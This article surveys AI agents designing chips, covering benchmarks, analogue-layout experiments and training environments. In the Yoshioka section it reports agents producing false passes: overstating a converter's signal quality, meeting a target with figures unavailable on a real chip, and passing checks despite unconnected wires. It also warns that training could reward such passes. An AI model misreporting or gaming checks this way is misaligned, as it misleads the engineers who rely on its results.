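The start-up Architect Labs announced in August that its AI had designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, after two human architects wrote the specification. Redwood runs on a field-programmable gate array, a ready-made chip that users can configure to behave like another circuit, so its logic has been tested on real hardware but its layout has not. Peddie (2026) writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". Agents are also said to have designed an entirely new architecture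 for another processor, Frostbite. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor in simulated tests. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, the figure was 3.83.

At least one AI-designed chip has been manufactured, although James wrote that the first Design Conductor processor, like all other AI-designed chips, had never been made in silicon. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes Enlightenment-1, a manufactured processor that runs Linux and performs about as well as Intel's old 80486SX. A program worked out its circuit in five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without using agents that work like engineers.

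As of late 2026, no chip that agents designed from specification to layout seems to have been manufactured. Jalapeño has been manufactured, but people led its design. Nobody knows whether agents' first chips would work more or less often than those of human teams, which reported a 14% success rate. Passing sign-off is weak evidence that a chip will work, because the human teams' failed chips had presumably passed it too.

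### Writing the circuit and writing the test

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the lack of industrial-grade benchmarks the main barrier to companies adopting such agents. Most existing benchmarks consist of small, self-contained tasks. Wang and colleagues tested their system on several of them, with different language models.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design 30 kinds of analogue circuit | GPT-5 | 92.7% of attempts passed |
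| Write a test program that compiles | GPT-4o | 97.6% |
| Write one that accepts a correct circuit | GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Write one that judges faulty circuits as the reference test does | GPT-4o | 50.5% |
| Write rules that 83 real designs must obey | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Caught 18.3% of planted errors |

The models were much better at designing a circuit to pass an existing test than at writing a good test. In the last row, formal checking software proved that the designs obeyed 57.8% of the rules and found violations of 33.3%. The designs were presumably sound, so most of the violated rules were probably wrong. The rules that held were mostly too weak to detect a planted error.

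To write a good test, an engineer has to imagine how a design might fail, and experience probably helps more with that than with writing the circuit. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would presumably do better in the three middle rows, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer. Verification already takes up more of engineers' time than any other step, and its share will grow if agents write circuits faster than anyone can write good tests for them.

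### Analogue and radio-frequency design

Analogue circuits handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. Every chip that takes input from a microphone or sensor, or receives a radio signal, needs some. A slightly weak digital signal still counts as a one, but an analogue circuit passes on every small disturbance. At radio frequencies even a short piece of wire affects the circuit, as the lead to the capacitor did in the TEA laser, so designers have to consider the layout from the start.

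The case that tacit knowledge still matters is strongest here. Models have few public designs to learn from, and less of a common style to learn, because two good designers may lay out the same circuit quite differently. Yoshioka (2026) writes in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* that most teams keep past designs in proprietary formats and under confidentiality agreements, with the intent behind them "only in the designers' heads".

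Yoshioka found that general coding agents could design analogue circuits. Agents based on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took four analogue blocks from specification to sign-off in a public 130-nanometre process. None of the models had special training in circuits. GPT-6.1 Sol designed one block, a clock generator, from the specification alone in 52 hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed another, a converter that turns a voltage into an 11-bit number.

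The converter contains an array of small capacitors, grouped by the binary digit they represent. The agent followed the textbook rule of arranging each group symmetrically around the same centre. But when it simulated the finished layout with stray capacitances, the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio had dropped from 66.0 to 57.7 decibels, below the target of 60. The agent removed one kind of stray capacitance at a time until it found the cause. The capacitors for the smaller digits were too widely scattered, and their long wires disturbed the balance between the digits. The agent rearranged the groups in concentric rings, and the ratio recovered to 63.6 decibels.

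Yoshioka calls problems like this classic traps of analogue layout. An experienced designer would probably have avoided this one, just as using the thick bar avoids chatter in a long brass part. The agent lacked that experience but could run experiments instead, because each round of simulation took at most tens of minutes and used no material. Even so, finding and repairing such faults was the slowest stage, at 8 to 14 hours. A Gemini agent designing a 13-bit converter hit the same problem and also found the cause, but it stopped without fixing the layout because nobody had told it to continue.

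The agents were much worse at judging whether they had succeeded. Yoshioka describes them as faithful to the checks they have but "completely blind to everything those checks omit". The Claude agent first reported 67.0 decibels for the finished converter instead of the true 57.7, because the software treated capacitance between signal wires as capacitance to ground. In another run, an agent reached the target by correcting the converter's output with figures that would not be available on a real chip. A block of logic passed one of the standard checks although some of its wires were unconnected.

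A second AI agent rejected these false passes after re-running the checks and recalculating the results from the raw data. So the reviewer doesn't have to be human. But a person, drawing on experience of what usually goes wrong, had designed the review procedure and written the layout guideline that all the 11-bit converter runs received.

The simulations also left out some effects that make analogue design hard. Simulations of the finished layout omitted electrical noise for two of the four blocks, and random differences between components meant to be identical for all four. Nobody has manufactured the circuits. The fastest ran at up to 1 GHz, and none was a radio receiver or transmitter, so the study is only weak evidence about radio-frequency design.

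Agents also struggle to diagnose faults from symptoms. Yoshioka gave six tasks in a confidential commercial process to two models that a university can run on its own servers. Kimi K3 passed five and MiniMax M3 passed two. Both failed the last task, which was to find three hidden defects in a voltage regulator that sometimes failed to start and whose output sagged under load. Engineers who test a returned chip do similar work but can't look inside the chip as easily. Kimi K3 ran out of time on this task, so a longer time limit or a stronger model might have been enough.

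### The architects' reasons

A finished chip doesn't show which options its designers rejected. A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes the answer piece by piece. Many operators of Nvidia and AMD chips gain speed by giving each phase its own group of chips. OpenAI rejected that option and decided to use every Jalapeño chip for both phases. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between the phases changes during the day and from year to year, so if the groups were separate, one would often be idle while work queued for the other.

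Jalapeño's layout shows that the chip handles both phases, but not the forecast behind that decision. The reason is public in this case, but at most companies such a reason might be remembered only by whoever argued for it. An agent designing the next chip could then repeat a choice that no longer made sense. OpenAI's engineers also said their specification took shape during the design work, through repeated measurement and change, so even a complete first specification would have missed many of the reasons.

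Agents also seem to have had the most help with architecture. People wrote Redwood's architectural specification, and *Design Conductor 2.0* reports that the first version was weak at reasoning about architecture and understanding timing, and that it needed very precise specifications.

Lost reasons matter less when an agent has a good simulator, because it can work some of them out again. For example, it could simulate Jalapeño with separate and shared groups of chips under many mixes of traffic, and it would see chips sitting idle. OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%. Agents can also use simulators to test published ideas. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), one agent turns each research paper into a prediction about the filter and a test that could refute it, and another runs the simulations.

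Even experienced architects can only forecast what traffic to expect in three years, and they can't get the answer from simulation. A company with good records of how customers use its products could give an agent much of the information behind those forecasts.

### Design archives and training environments

Chip companies have large private archives of past designs, and one of Yoshioka's experiments suggests how useful these might be. Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed the 11-bit converter under three conditions. In the first, it received a package based on an older converter, with the circuit, design notes and pictures of how the blocks were arranged, but no confidential figures or finished layout. In the second, it had only the specification. In the third, it also had to model and check each block before combining them.

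| | Older design | Specification only | Specification and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first valid layout | 0.9 hours | 8.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Final area (square microns) | 35,723 | 99,745 | 55,498 |
| Final signal quality (target 60 decibels) | 63.7 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Time to sign-off | 18.9 hours | Not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Extra help | None | Four human hints and a stronger model | A stronger model |

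The older design helped the agent mainly with the layout, where designers use much of their unwritten judgement. It made little difference to the circuit itself, which met the specification on paper in all three conditions. The agent could copy the arrangement of the blocks without anyone explaining it, much as Intel's engineers copied the bends in a pipe. The comparison seems to use only one run per condition, so the exact savings are uncertain, but the differences in area and layout time are large.

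The package took little work to make, because a script exported the old design as text and removed the confidential details. A company could do the same for hundreds of designs. If it ran an open model such as Kimi K3 on its own servers, it could leave the confidential details in. The old designs would help least with a chip unlike any the company had made before.

AI developers are also trying to train models directly on chip design. In September OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model meant to operate Synopsys's tools, interpret their output and revise designs to improve power, speed and area. Huxiu describes start-ups that sell training environments, in which a model attempts a design task using the tools provided and software scores the result. A model can attempt these tasks far more often than any engineer could.

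Good scores are harder to provide than tasks. According to Huxiu, a change that looks like an improvement before layout often is not one after layout, and finding out can take days. A quicker score could mislead the model, as reviewers' scores for drawings could. Training could also reward false passes like those in Yoshioka's experiments, unless the environment includes the checks that exposed them.

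The most reliable score would come from manufactured chips, including the majority that did not work the first time. Chip companies hold most of these test results and the records of what their engineers did next. OpenAI can use its own results from Jalapeño, but other chip designers may hesitate to share theirs with a company that now also designs chips.
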